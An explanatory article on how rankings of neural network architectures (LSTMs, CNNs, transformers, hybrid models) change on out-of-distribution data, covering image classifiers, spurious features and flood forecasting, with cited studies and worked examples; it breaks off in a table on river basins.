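# How neural network architectures rank outside their training data in safety-critical uses

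## What a ranking of architectures measures, and why it can change on new data

A neural network's architecture determines which parts of the input the network combines, in what order, and which of its numerical weights it uses more than once. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers who need a model to forecast floods, steer a drone or flag a deteriorating patient usually have several architectures to choose from, and they choose largely by ranking the architectures' scores on data held back from training. But a safety-critical system is also used, often when it matters most, in conditions its training data did not cover, such as a river higher than any on record or a hospital with different scanners.

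Researchers call test data in-distribution when they come from the same conditions as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from conditions that differ in a stated way. A ranking reversal occurs when model A beats model B on one test and loses to it on another. Architecture is only one possible cause of a reversal, and telling the causes apart takes more work than producing the ranking.

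### What each architecture builds in

A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. A common kind is the LSTM (long short-term memory), whose gates control what the memory keeps. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) describes a recurrent layer as one function reused at every step, so the design builds in the assumption that the rule linking past and present stays the same throughout the sequence.

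Convolutional networks (CNNs) apply the same small filter across an image or a time series. This design builds in the assumptions that neighbouring elements are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Both suit photographs, where adjacent pixels tend to vary together.

A transformer relates all parts of its input to one another through learned attention weights. When applied to images, it is called a vision transformer. *Grid-to-Graph* (2021) treats a transformer layer as a graph in which every element connects to every other. The design therefore has few built-in assumptions about which parts belong together, so the model has to learn more of this from the training data.

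Hybrid models combine a learned network with equations from physics or engineering, on the assumption that the equations still hold outside the training data. According to *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues, 2026), specialists in ship performance call these grey-box models, to distinguish them from white-box models, which use only equations, and black-box models, which use only data.

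An architecture's inductive bias is its built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. This bias has little visible effect where training examples are dense, because the examples determine the model's output, but farther from the training data it can determine the output by itself.

### How researchers make a ranking

A university course, ML Foundations (2021), describes an ideal workflow in which researchers collect data, split them into training, validation and test sets, train and tune the model, and only then compute its test accuracy. Repeating this for several architectures and sorting them by test accuracy produces a ranking. According to the course, people typically download data with a fixed split and use the same test set repeatedly. The test set then gradually becomes part of the tuning.

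What a ranking measures depends largely on how researchers hold out the test data. In a random split, they draw the test records at random from the same pool as the training records, which measures how well a model fills the gaps between cases in its training data. In a chronological split, they test on the most recent data, which is closer to how a forecasting system is used. Researchers can also withhold whole environments. An environment is one set of conditions from which data come, such as a hospital, a river basin or a city, and withholding it tests how well a model transfers to a place absent from its training data. Finally, researchers can withhold the extremes by training on ordinary values and testing on the largest.

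Replacing a random split with a chronological one can overturn a ranking. Chittamuru and colleagues predicted the fuel consumption of a Canadian icebreaker from about 3.88 million records, one per second. They scored models by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. On a random split, two methods built from many decision trees, random forest and XGBoost, scored 0.99 and 0.98. On a chronological split of the same records, they fell to −0.36 and −0.10, while simple linear models improved and overtook them. The random split inflated the tree methods' scores because consecutive records are nearly identical, so almost every test record had a near-copy in the training set. None of these models is a neural network, but any model flexible enough to memorise near-copies would probably benefit from this leak too.

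*FLUXtrapolation* (Fries, Jung and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that holds out data in three of these ways. Models predict how much carbon and water ecosystems exchange with the air, using weather and satellite readings from 207 measuring sites. One test trains models on 2015–2018 and evaluates them on 2019–2022 at the same sites, another withholds 40 sites at random, and the hardest withholds the 40 hottest sites. For water loss, the best model's median hourly error rose from 3.9 to 4.7 to 5.6 across the three tests. Withholding the hottest sites is only a mild version of withholding extremes, because "hottest" refers to annual average temperature, not to record-breaking days.

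A model's score also depends on which environment is withheld from training. *Temporal Pseudo-RGB Encoding for Label-Free Detection of VEEV Infection* (2026) tested two image models on virus-infected cells, withholding each row of the laboratory plates in turn. The better model's accuracy ranged from 87.7% to 93.9% depending on the row, but it beat the other model on every row. Testing on a single row would therefore have given the correct ranking but an unreliable estimate of accuracy.

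### How new data can differ

In covariate shift, the inputs X change, but the relation between X and the outcome to predict, Y, stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then applied to cartoons of them. The pixels look very different from those in the training photographs, but the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

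Concept shift changes the relation between inputs and labels. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the example of a threshold that has been raised, so that some inputs that used to be positive are now negative, though the inputs themselves are the same. No architecture can detect this change from the inputs alone. A missing variable can produce the same effect. Fries and colleagues note that soil properties are only partly observed, so identical weather can go with different water loss at two sites, as if the relation between weather and water loss had changed.

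Input values beyond the training range deserve separate treatment. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) point out that training data fix the relation between inputs X and outcomes Y only where training inputs occur. Outside that region, any relation is consistent with the training distribution. Concept shift is usually defined as an average difference between the old relation and the new one, so it has no determinate value there. Chen and Xia instead match new inputs with training inputs, mostly nearby ones, and compare the outcomes across the matched pairs.

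A model's behavior beyond its training range then depends on its inductive bias, and sometimes every candidate fails. *SSA* (2025) reports a test of transformers that had learned to infer linear functions from a few examples. The training functions had coefficients drawn from a normal distribution with a spread of one. As the spread grew in the test functions, the error rose sharply for both full and attention-only transformers.

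Real shifts usually mix these kinds, in proportions that may not match intuition about which shifts are hardest. Fries and colleagues measured the change in inputs by training a classifier to tell training records from test records, taking higher accuracy to mean a larger shift. To isolate the change in the relation between inputs and output, they reweighted the test records to resemble the training inputs and measured the excess error that remained. The input shift grew from later years to new sites to hot sites, but the change in the relation did not follow that order. For water loss, it was pronounced for later years and hot sites, and smaller for randomly chosen new sites. Two architectures could therefore rank differently on two tests of similar overall difficulty, because one handles unfamiliar inputs better and the other handles a changed relation better.

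### Measuring a change of order

The standard measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of models. A pair is concordant if both tests put the two models in the same order, and discordant if the tests disagree. Then

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1, exact opposites give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Suppose three models have these invented errors, where lower is better:

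| Model | Familiar data | New site 1 | New site 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| B | 2.1 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| C | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |

At site 1, A and B have swapped but both still beat C. Two pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so τ = (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. At site 2 the order is unchanged and τ is 1. Yet the swap at site 1 involves a difference of only 0.1, which hardly matters, while at site 2 the wrong choice between A and B, which used to make almost no difference, now doubles the error. Tau depends on the models' order but not on the size of the gaps between them, so *Severe but Harmless* (2026), a stress test of time-series forecasters, reports each model's relative change in error separately from tau. Tau is also coarse when there are few models. Swapping one pair changes it by 0.67 with three models and by about 0.10 with seven.

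Models can make larger errors on new data and still keep the same ranking. *A comparison between geostatistical and machine learning models for spatio-temporal prediction* (2025) evaluated forecasts of fine-particle air pollution, first with random splits and then with whole spatial blocks withheld. Every model was less accurate on the withheld blocks, but the ranking did not change.

How much a ranking of architectures changes depends on how the new data differ from the training data. *Beyond Random Splits* (Chung, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 architectures that predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein. It held data out in four ways: by molecular scaffold (the core of the molecule), by clusters of similar molecules, by clusters of similar proteins, and by drug and protein together. When the models were ranked by validation error, only 7 of the 66 pairs reversed between the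 two chemical splits (Kendall's tau of 0.79). Between new scaffolds and new proteins 20 reversed (0.39), and between new scaffolds and the combined split 51 did (−0.55). The model that came first on the other three splits came last on the combined one. It led the combined split's winner by 0.104 on new scaffolds, where the average error was 0.950, and trailed it by 0.092 on the combined split, where the average was 1.321. Gaps of this size would matter to an engineer. Since all four tests are out-of-distribution, the result also counts against treating robustness to new data as a single property that an architecture has or lacks. On the final test data, the winner stayed the same for three of the splits and changed for new proteins.

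*HARENA* (2026) compared 17 architectures that recognise human activities from sensor readings, using 29 datasets. Rankings from two single datasets agreed with a median tau of 0.21, which means that about six in ten pairs of architectures kept their order. This figure probably overstates the disorder in a field with clear winners and losers, because all 17 had come within five points of the best on at least one dataset, and close competitors swap places easily. By contrast, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that rankings of image models carry over to other datasets surprisingly well, even though the accuracies do not.

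### The bracket experiment

Two models with the same test score can behave differently on new data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens on a task simple enough to analyze. They trained small networks to accept or reject strings of up to 40 round brackets. The networks could learn either of two rules. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to come after the opening bracket it matches.

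Li and colleagues trained networks on strings of brackets that could be classified by either of two rules. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the nesting rule requires every bracket to be properly matched. The string `(())` passes both rules, but `())(` passes only the counting rule, because its third bracket has no opening bracket to match. Half of the million training examples satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a network could score perfectly in training with either one. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal counts and bad nesting, and treated rejection as the right answer. On this set, a network that uses the nesting rule scores 100% and one that uses the counting rule scores 0%.

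Every LSTM that had mastered the familiar data scored above 60%, so none had learned the counting rule. The 270 transformers, all at least 99% accurate on familiar data, had widely spread scores, with one peak near 0% and a smaller one near 90%. Of these transformers, 24.4% followed the counting rule perfectly. Another 18 scored near 55% because they accepted any unfamiliar string that began with an opening bracket. They didn't use this shortcut on the familiar data, where it would have failed.

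This is fairly strong evidence about the LSTM architecture, since the LSTMs leaned towards nesting in every run, which agrees with earlier work on recurrent networks. It is weaker evidence about transformers in general, because the results of the 270 transformers varied with the number of layers. Of the 66 perfect counters, 61 had one layer, 5 had three and none had two. Single-layer models made up a third of the transformers, and without them the share of perfect counters drops from 24.4% to under 3%. The LSTMs were also larger, with around 250,000 parameters against 53,000 to 153,000 for the transformers. The LSTM ranks first here only because the researchers treated nesting as the correct rule. If the application had required counting, the same outputs would have put the counting transformers first, and the training data does not determine which rule the application needs.

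The result about the seed is harder to dispute. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, and changing it produces a different model of the same design. Li and colleagues varied the initial weights and the order of the training examples and held everything else fixed. Either change alone could move the score on the unfamiliar strings by more than 90 points without affecting accuracy on familiar ones. A team that trained one LSTM and one transformer would have seen a tie on the ordinary test. On the separating strings, it might have found anything from a large win for the LSTM to a win for the transformer, since three of the transformers rejected every string.

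Toy tasks exaggerate the effect of random variation, and Li and colleagues expect it to matter less in larger models. But *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found the same pattern in practical systems across many domains. For example, the same stress test changed different decisions in LSTMs that differed only in their random seed. This is a particular worry for hospital models, which can pass the same test and behave differently in the clinic.

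### What else goes into a ranking

A published ranking compares trained models, which can differ in more than architecture. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) argues that many factors besides a method's merit can make it look superior.

A model trained on more examples, or more varied ones, may generalise better whatever its design. Changing the split can also change the amount of training data. Chung and colleagues' combined split left about 352,000 training pairs, while their protein split had 511,000. They therefore cut the protein training set to the smaller size five separate times. The graph-based model that ranked first on the combined split did not gain that advantage in any of the five, so sample size is an unlikely explanation for the reversal.

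The effect of pretraining (earlier training on a large general dataset) is harder to separate from that of architecture. Some of Chung and colleagues' 12 designs represented the drug with a pretrained language model for molecules, while others used a graph network that learned from the binding data alone. A performance gap between the two kinds reflects both architecture and pretraining. All 12 designs used the same frozen pretrained model for the protein, so comparisons of how they handle the protein are less affected by this problem.

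The loss is the quantity that training minimises, and models trained with different losses can look equally good on average but differ in how large their errors get. Fries and colleagues compared a plain feed-forward network with Group DRO, a method meant to protect the worst cases by minimising the loss on the group of training data where it is highest. Their median errors were fairly close, but 90% of the hottest sites had weekly errors below 4.0 with the plain network, compared with 7.3 with Group DRO.

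Tuning can change the rule that an architecture learns. In the bracket experiment, 18 of the 30 single-layer transformers trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, learned the first-bracket shortcut. With weight decay, all the single-layer models learned to count brackets. The validation data matter too, because a model tuned on random records may end up with different settings from one tuned on withheld sites. Fries and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark in effect compares combinations of model and validation strategy. The choice of metric can also change the ranking. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared two standard classifiers on 100 datasets under six common metrics, and on 31% of the datasets the winner depended on the metric.

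The last factor is the random seed, and some models need more runs than others to average out its effect. In the virus study, the standard deviation across five seeds was at most 0.35 percentage points for the better model and between 2 and 3 points for the other. Chung and colleagues retrained three of their 12 architectures with three seeds each. The direction of their main reversal held, but the middle of that ranking, where models score close together, has not been checked this way.

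## Image classifiers: does a better benchmark score carry over to new images?

Much of the evidence that image models keep their order on a new dataset goes back to an experiment with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. By 2019 researchers had been comparing models on the same ImageNet images for almost ten years, and some of the progress might have come from tuning to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new test set, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and hired online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They also built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes.

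Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But their order hardly changed. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, ranked 64th on both ImageNet tests, and the much deeper ResNet-152 ranked 21st on both. The leading model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but those two had started only 0.4 points apart, and both scored 72.2% on the new images.

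Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy dropped because the new images were slightly harder, not because models had been tuned to the old ones. Tuning should have made the newest models lose the most, since they came after the most rounds of it, but they lost less than older models did. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels. So a detail of how people select photographs can change a score by more than ten points and leave the ranking nearly intact.

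### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the test to more than 3,000 models and to larger shifts, including satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new cameras. They trained many models on the same data, measured each one's accuracy on familiar and on new images, and fitted a straight line through the resulting points.

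Before fitting the line, they convert each accuracy to the probit scale, using the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, Φ⁻¹. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The conversion is needed because accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, while a straight line can. Recht and colleagues' line for ImageNet, fitted to the raw percentages, was

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

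which predicts a negative accuracy for any model that scores below about 18%.

A model's effective robustness is its distance above the line, which is usually fitted to models trained only on the familiar data. It measures how much better the model does on new images than its ordinary score would predict. Recht and colleagues' published accuracies are enough for a small example. A real analysis fits the line to all the models, but here it simply passes through AlexNet and ResNet-152. On the probit scale AlexNet goes from 0.164 to −0.151 and ResNet-152 from 0.782 to 0.440, so the line is

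new probit = 0.956 × original probit − 0.308

| Model | Original images | New images | Line's prediction | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | (fixes the line) | |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | (fixes the line) | |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 62.3% | −0.4 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 72.6% | −0.4 |
| Invented model | 74.2% | 67.0% | 62.3% | +4.7 |

The two real models score within half a point of the prediction. The invented model would match ResNet-152 on new images despite scoring four points lower on the original ones, so an engineer who looked only at the original scores would not choose it.

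Miller and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour classifiers, CNNs and vision transformers mostly fell on the same line. Changing the tuning, stopping the training early or using less training data moved a model along that line. If this held everywhere, engineers could choose an architecture by its benchmark score alone, because architectures with the same score would do equally well on new images. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) builds on this pattern to predict accuracy on new, unlabelled data.

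The fitted line explained 99.6% of the variation between 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet test (an R² of 0.996) and 98.4% between 162 models on satellite images. On the wildlife photographs, it explained 88% for models pretrained on ImageNet and only 54% for models trained from scratch. The models in these fits range from poor to excellent, so even a line with a very high R² can easily separate AlexNet from ResNet-152 but may not show which of two leading models is better.

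### Why there would be a line at all

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line can arise. Suppose the inputs of two classes form round clouds in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, each with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ, scaled to length one, classifies each input x by the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), so on the probit scale its accuracy is θ·μ/σ, the distance from the class centre to the decision boundary in units of spread.

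Now let the data change. The centre becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length one, and the spread becomes γσ. Putting these into the same formula gives

new probit = (α/γ) × old probit + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ)

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier, and the second is the departure from that line. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so θ·Δ is close to zero, on the order of 1/√d.

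All of this assumes that the direction of change is unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. If the data shift along a feature that only some classifiers use heavily, θ·Δ is large for those classifiers and small for the ones that ignore it, and the points scatter. Miller and colleagues make this point about shifts chosen by an adversary who knows the models, but a shortcut that stops working in a new place would have much the same effect.

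The model also helps to explain one of the exceptions to the pattern. Adding plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images lowered R² to 0.44. Plain noise varies equally in all directions, while natural images vary far more in some directions than in others, so the noise changes the shape of the data cloud. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise varied in the same directions as the images. The pattern also failed for tissue images from several hospitals.

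Models pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10 or satellite images stayed on the common line, but those trained further on wildlife photographs followed a different one. One untested explanation from Miller and colleagues is that ImageNet's variety of camera angles may help with wildlife cameras in new positions, but would help less with satellite images, which are all taken from directly above.

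### Convolutional networks against vision transformers

Around 2021, several studies reported that vision transformers did better than CNNs on new images, which suggested that architectures do not all fall on one line. Many of the comparisons were uneven. According to *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), researchers had been comparing ResNet-50, a CNN with about 25 million parameters, with a transformer that had about 86 million. The paper instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters and almost the same ImageNet accuracy (76.8%, against 76.9% for ResNet-50).

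With the models matched in this way, the transformer was no better than the CNN at resisting adversarial attacks, which deliberately alter an image to cause an error, as long as the CNN was trained with the transformer's recipe. The transformer still did better on out-of-distribution images, and the paper attributed this to its self-attention mechanism. In the terms used above, the paper claimed that the transformer had effective robustness and the CNN did not.

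*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) disputed the idea that robustness to out-of-distribution images requires self-attention. It reports that a CNN with a few redesigned components could match or beat DeiT, a transformer, on such images. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) made a broader comparison in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, testing 13 models from four families. BiT and ConvNeXt are convolutional. BiT consists of ResNet variants, while ConvNeXt is a newer design that borrows many choices from transformers but has no self-attention. The other two families, ViT and Swin, are transformers.

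All 13 models had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger version of ImageNet, and then trained on the usual 1,000 classes. Pinto and colleagues kept each family's own training recipe because using the same recipe for both can severely hurt the performance of one. The comparison is therefore useful for choosing a finished model, but a difference between two families may come from the recipe rather than the architecture.

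They used four sets of new images. ImageNet-V2 is the test set that Recht and colleagues built, ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that researchers chose because ResNets got them wrong. These are the accuracies in percent for five of the larger models, each with the image preprocessing recommended for it:

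| Model | Original | V2 | Renditions | Sketches | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-XL (CNN) | 86.6 | 77.2 | 66.0 | 52.7 | 61.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L (CNN) | 86.3 | 76.8 | 64.6 | 50.1 | 58.2 |
| Swin-L (transformer) | 86.0 | 76.5 | 64.4 | 49.1 | 59.0 |
| BiT-R152×4 (CNN) | 84.5 | 74.4 | 54.1 | 41.2 | 58.5 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 84.3 | 74.2 | 61.8 | 46.2 | 46.4 |

The models rank in the same order on V2 as on the original images (Kendall's tau is 1). Tau falls to 0.8 on renditions and sketches and to 0.6 on ImageNet-A. The last two models show the clearest reversal. They are 0.2 points apart on the original images, but the transformer leads by 7.7 points on renditions and the CNN leads by 12.2 points on ImageNet-A.

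This is hard to attribute to convolution or attention as such, because ConvNeXt is also convolutional and does well on renditions, and Swin is a transformer and does well on ImageNet-A. The ranking on ImageNet-A also depends on how the images were prepared. BiT beat the transformer there with 58.5% accuracy, but dropped to 30.8%, well behind the transformer's 47.1%, when Pinto and colleagues shrank and cropped every image in the same standard way.

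Pretraining also mattered more than architecture. Pinto and colleagues tested versions of ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B, two models of nearly equal size, that had not been pretrained on the larger ImageNet. Without that pretraining, ConvNeXt-B lost 1.8 points on the original images and almost 17 on ImageNet-A, and Swin-B lost about as much. The two models were less than 3 points apart on ImageNet-A with or without the pretraining. Pinto and colleagues criticise an earlier study that compared transformers pretrained on the larger set with CNNs that were not. A pretraining effect of this size could easily account for the transformers' lead in that study.

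ConvNeXt-XL was the most accurate model on the original images and on all four new sets, so the paper's conclusion that there was no clear winner holds only for other properties, such as calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On the original images, Swin-B's confidence was off by 8.4 points on average and that of ViT-B/16, a smaller ViT, by 1.4. On renditions the order reversed, with 2.2 points for Swin-B and 5.2 for ViT-B/16. Someone who picked the better-calibrated of the two on the original images would have picked the worse one for renditions, which matters in any system that hands uncertain cases to a person.

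Some of these other measures were unstable. Pinto and colleagues scored models from −100 to 100 on whether they were less confident when wrong. On renditions, Swin-L was the only model above zero, at 36.5. With the other preprocessing, it scored −25.4, although its accuracy changed by only 0.2 points. A ranking on this measure probably shouldn't be the only basis for a decision.

Pinto and colleagues also tested whether attention protects a model from shortcuts. They joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of an object in each image, so that in training either half was enough to give the right answer. After training, all 13 models still scored above 95% when the photograph was scrambled, but fell to about 50%, which is chance, when the digit was scrambled. Both CNNs and transformers had learned to use the digit, which was easier, and largely ignored the photograph.

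These comparisons cover no model released after 2022, and they concern photographs, so they don't settle how well vision transformers work in driving. The claim that self-attention by itself makes image models robust has not held up well, since ConvNeXt is robust without it. In a much larger 2022 NeurIPS study of transfer tasks, Wenzel and colleagues found that in-distribution accuracy was the best single predictor of accuracy on new data, but that many conclusions from earlier studies held only on some datasets.

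### When the line breaks

A spurious feature is one that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a case from chest X-rays. Many images of collapsed lungs in one dataset also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube scores well on such data but can miss untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis. A model that relies more on the tube would do worse on those patients, despite its higher benchmark score.

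Researchers have known for some years that models with better benchmark scores can do worse on new images. Although earlier surveys gave the impression that this almost never happens, Teney, Lin and colleagues found such cases in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* by comparing a more diverse selection of models than usual. This suggests that some of the neat linear relationships between the two scores are partly due to the choice of models. If every model in a study relies on the same shortcut to the same degree, the study cannot show how relying on it less would affect accuracy on new images.

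*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels, combined with nuisance features that carry no real information about the label, can also be enough to turn the correlation negative. Roughly, a model can fit a mislabelled example only by using some accidental property of it. This may add little error on familiar data, where those properties stay within their usual range, but it causes errors when they change. For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting error.

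In other cases the failure is present in the test data, but the average score doesn't show it. Suppose that a new wildlife camera takes 80 photographs by day and 20 in infrared at night. Model A classifies 70% of the day photographs and 50% of the night ones correctly, and model B classifies 85% and 30% correctly. Model B is more accurate overall, 74% to 66%, but much worse at night. Real gaps can be this large. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports that ordinary training reached only 57.3% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually indicates the type of bird.

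Kumar raised this figure to 80.8% by rebalancing the training data. After training, his method slightly alters the training images and records which predictions flip. Images that fit the shortcut rarely flip, because one shared rule covers them all, while the exceptions flip often. Training with known group labels did only somewhat better, at 85.8%. Kumar's result comes from a single preprint, but rebalancing added more than 20 points, far more than the gap between ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B on any of Pinto and colleagues' tests.

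Newer and larger models still have this problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large vision-language models, which take both images and text, on cases built around spurious cues. The best model scored 37.9%. Models released since mid-2025 may well do better.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden failures of this kind in standard benchmarks. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which new images each model classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a subset of the new images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. Trying every possible subset would take far too long, so OODSelect gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to lower the correlation between ordinary accuracy and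 accuracy on the subset. A penalty keeps the subset at the chosen size.

The subsets were sometimes very large. On chest X-rays from a hospital system left out of training, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the new images was 0.86 overall, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 images. On wildlife photographs from a new camera, the correlation was 0.89 overall, but −0.77 on a subset of about 1,000 of the 6,122 images. The photographs in this subset showed animals partly hidden or in infrared, while the rest tended to resemble the training photographs, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

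A search this flexible might find a negative correlation in any large dataset, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation on another. On the chest X-rays, the correlation changed in strength but stayed negative even when the two groups shared no architecture family, for example with ResNets in one and vision transformers in the other. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that most models got wrong showed almost none, so the method was not simply collecting hard or mislabelled images. The search also found little on PACS, where models have to recognise objects in sketches. The largest subset there with a clearly negative correlation was 6% of the images.

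The method's main weakness is that it shows that better models do worse on certain images but not which feature misleads them. Salaudeen and colleagues had clinical records for the X-rays and found that one group of lung-lining conditions was more common in the selected images (68% against 61%). The difference is modest, and they had no such records for most of the other datasets.

### Whether a benchmark on the line tests for shortcuts

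Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a strong positive line between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data is evidence that the benchmark did not test the effect of spurious features. Many researchers had taken this pattern, known as accuracy on the line, as a sign that such features rarely do harm in practice. But if a benchmark changed a spurious feature enough to hurt the models that use it, the feature would raise their accuracy on familiar data and lower it on new data, so the two accuracies could not rise together. For the change to be large enough, the link between the spurious feature and the label has to reverse on the new data or become much weaker relative to the noise, according to an earlier paper by Salaudeen et al., *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks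 for Causal Representation Learning*.

An audit of the leading benchmarks found that, in most of them, models with higher accuracy on the original data also tended to have higher accuracy on the new data. The researchers argue that ranking architectures on such a benchmark shows which one makes the best use of all the cues in the data, including cues that might be missing in a hospital or on a road. They recommend benchmarks in which events have already broken the usual associations, as a pandemic does, and advise against averaging results across datasets.

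In the OODSelect paper, Salaudeen and colleagues discuss a reasonable reply, which they associate with Wenzel and colleagues. A feature that still helps on average in new places may not be spurious. Grass in the background is real evidence that an animal is a cow, and a model that ignored it would make more mistakes overall. On this view, the line shows that the cues in the training data are mostly good, and a test built to penalize their use represents conditions that few models will face.

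Salaudeen and colleagues answer that a bias can be so common that it appears in both the training data and the test data. A model that relies on it then seems to generalise well but fails the people the bias misdescribes. This answer is convincing where errors harm particular people and good average accuracy does not make up for them, as when a model misses a collapsed lung. It is less convincing for tasks such as sorting holiday photographs, where users care mostly about average accuracy.

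Both sides also depend on what the new data will be like. If an engineer expects the deployment data to resemble the benchmark's new images, in the same proportions, they can rely on the line and choose the model with the best ordinary score. If the system might meet mostly night-time images, or mostly untreated patients, relying on the line could lead them to choose the wrong model, and the overall accuracy on the new images would not show this.

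## River floods: recurrent networks, transformers and hybrid models

Engineers can foresee two ways a flood model may have to work outside its training data. Many rivers have no gauge, so the model has to work on rivers it wasn't trained on. The floods that matter most may also be larger than any on record.

Rainfall–runoff models estimate how much water a river carries from the weather over the land that drains into it (its basin, or catchment). Hydrologists often divide the day's volume of water by the basin's area to express the flow in millimetres a day, the same units as rainfall. For a basin of 100 square kilometres, 73 mm a day is about 84 cubic metres a second.

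A model needs past weather as well as today's to predict river flow, because wet soil absorbs less rain than dry soil and snow can store water for months. Deep learning models usually receive 365 days of rainfall, temperature and other variables, plus fixed properties of the basin such as slope and soil. Most of the tests below use observed weather, so errors in weather forecasts don't affect the comparison.

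### How hydrologists score a model

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *From RNNs to Transformers*, compared an LSTM with 11 transformer-style models, using scores that are standard in hydrology. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) compares a model's squared errors with those of a constant guess:

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − simulated)² / Σ(observed − average observed)²

As with R², 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE) combines three separate faults:

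KGE = 1 − √((r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²)

Here r is the correlation between simulated and observed flow, α is the ratio of their standard deviations, and β is the ratio of their averages. A model that times the rises and falls well but flattens them might have r = 0.9, α = 0.8 and β = 0.95, which gives a KGE of 0.77. Researchers calculate both scores for each basin and usually report the median.

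The high-flow bias (FHV) is the percentage by which a model overestimates or underestimates the highest 2% of flows. It compares the highest simulated flows with the highest observed flows regardless of when they occurred, so a model can get a good FHV while predicting a flood on the wrong date. The highest 2% also covers about a week per year on average, and most of those days are not dangerous floods.

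### Known rivers and new rivers

Earlier comparisons of LSTMs and transformers disagreed. Liu and colleagues cite one study in which transformers were 9% more accurate than LSTMs at predicting the flow of a spring, and another in which a standard transformer did worse than an LSTM and only a modified one did about as well. They therefore ran all their models through the same software on the same data. Two of the 11 models, PatchTST and TimesNet, took too long to train on hundreds of basins, which left nine for the tests described next.

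The main test used 531 basins in the United States. The models trained on 1999–2008 and then simulated 1989–1999 in the same basins. The LSTM came first with a median KGE of 0.80, and Crossformer, a transformer designed to relate input variables to one another, came second with 0.73. On 3,434 basins from around the world, the LSTM's lead over the best transformer grew to 0.11.

Liu and colleagues suggest a reason that fits the architectures' inductive biases. Self-attention by itself ignores the order of its inputs, so a transformer needs an added position signal to represent the order of the days. It can also easily overfit noisy measurements. An LSTM processes the days in order and carries a state forward, much as a basin stores water in its soil and snow.

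In the second test, Liu and colleagues withheld whole basins from training. They divided the 531 basins into three groups and tested each group with models trained on the other two.

| Model | KGE, known basins | KGE, new basins | High-flow bias, new basins |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.80 | 0.62 | −14.13% |
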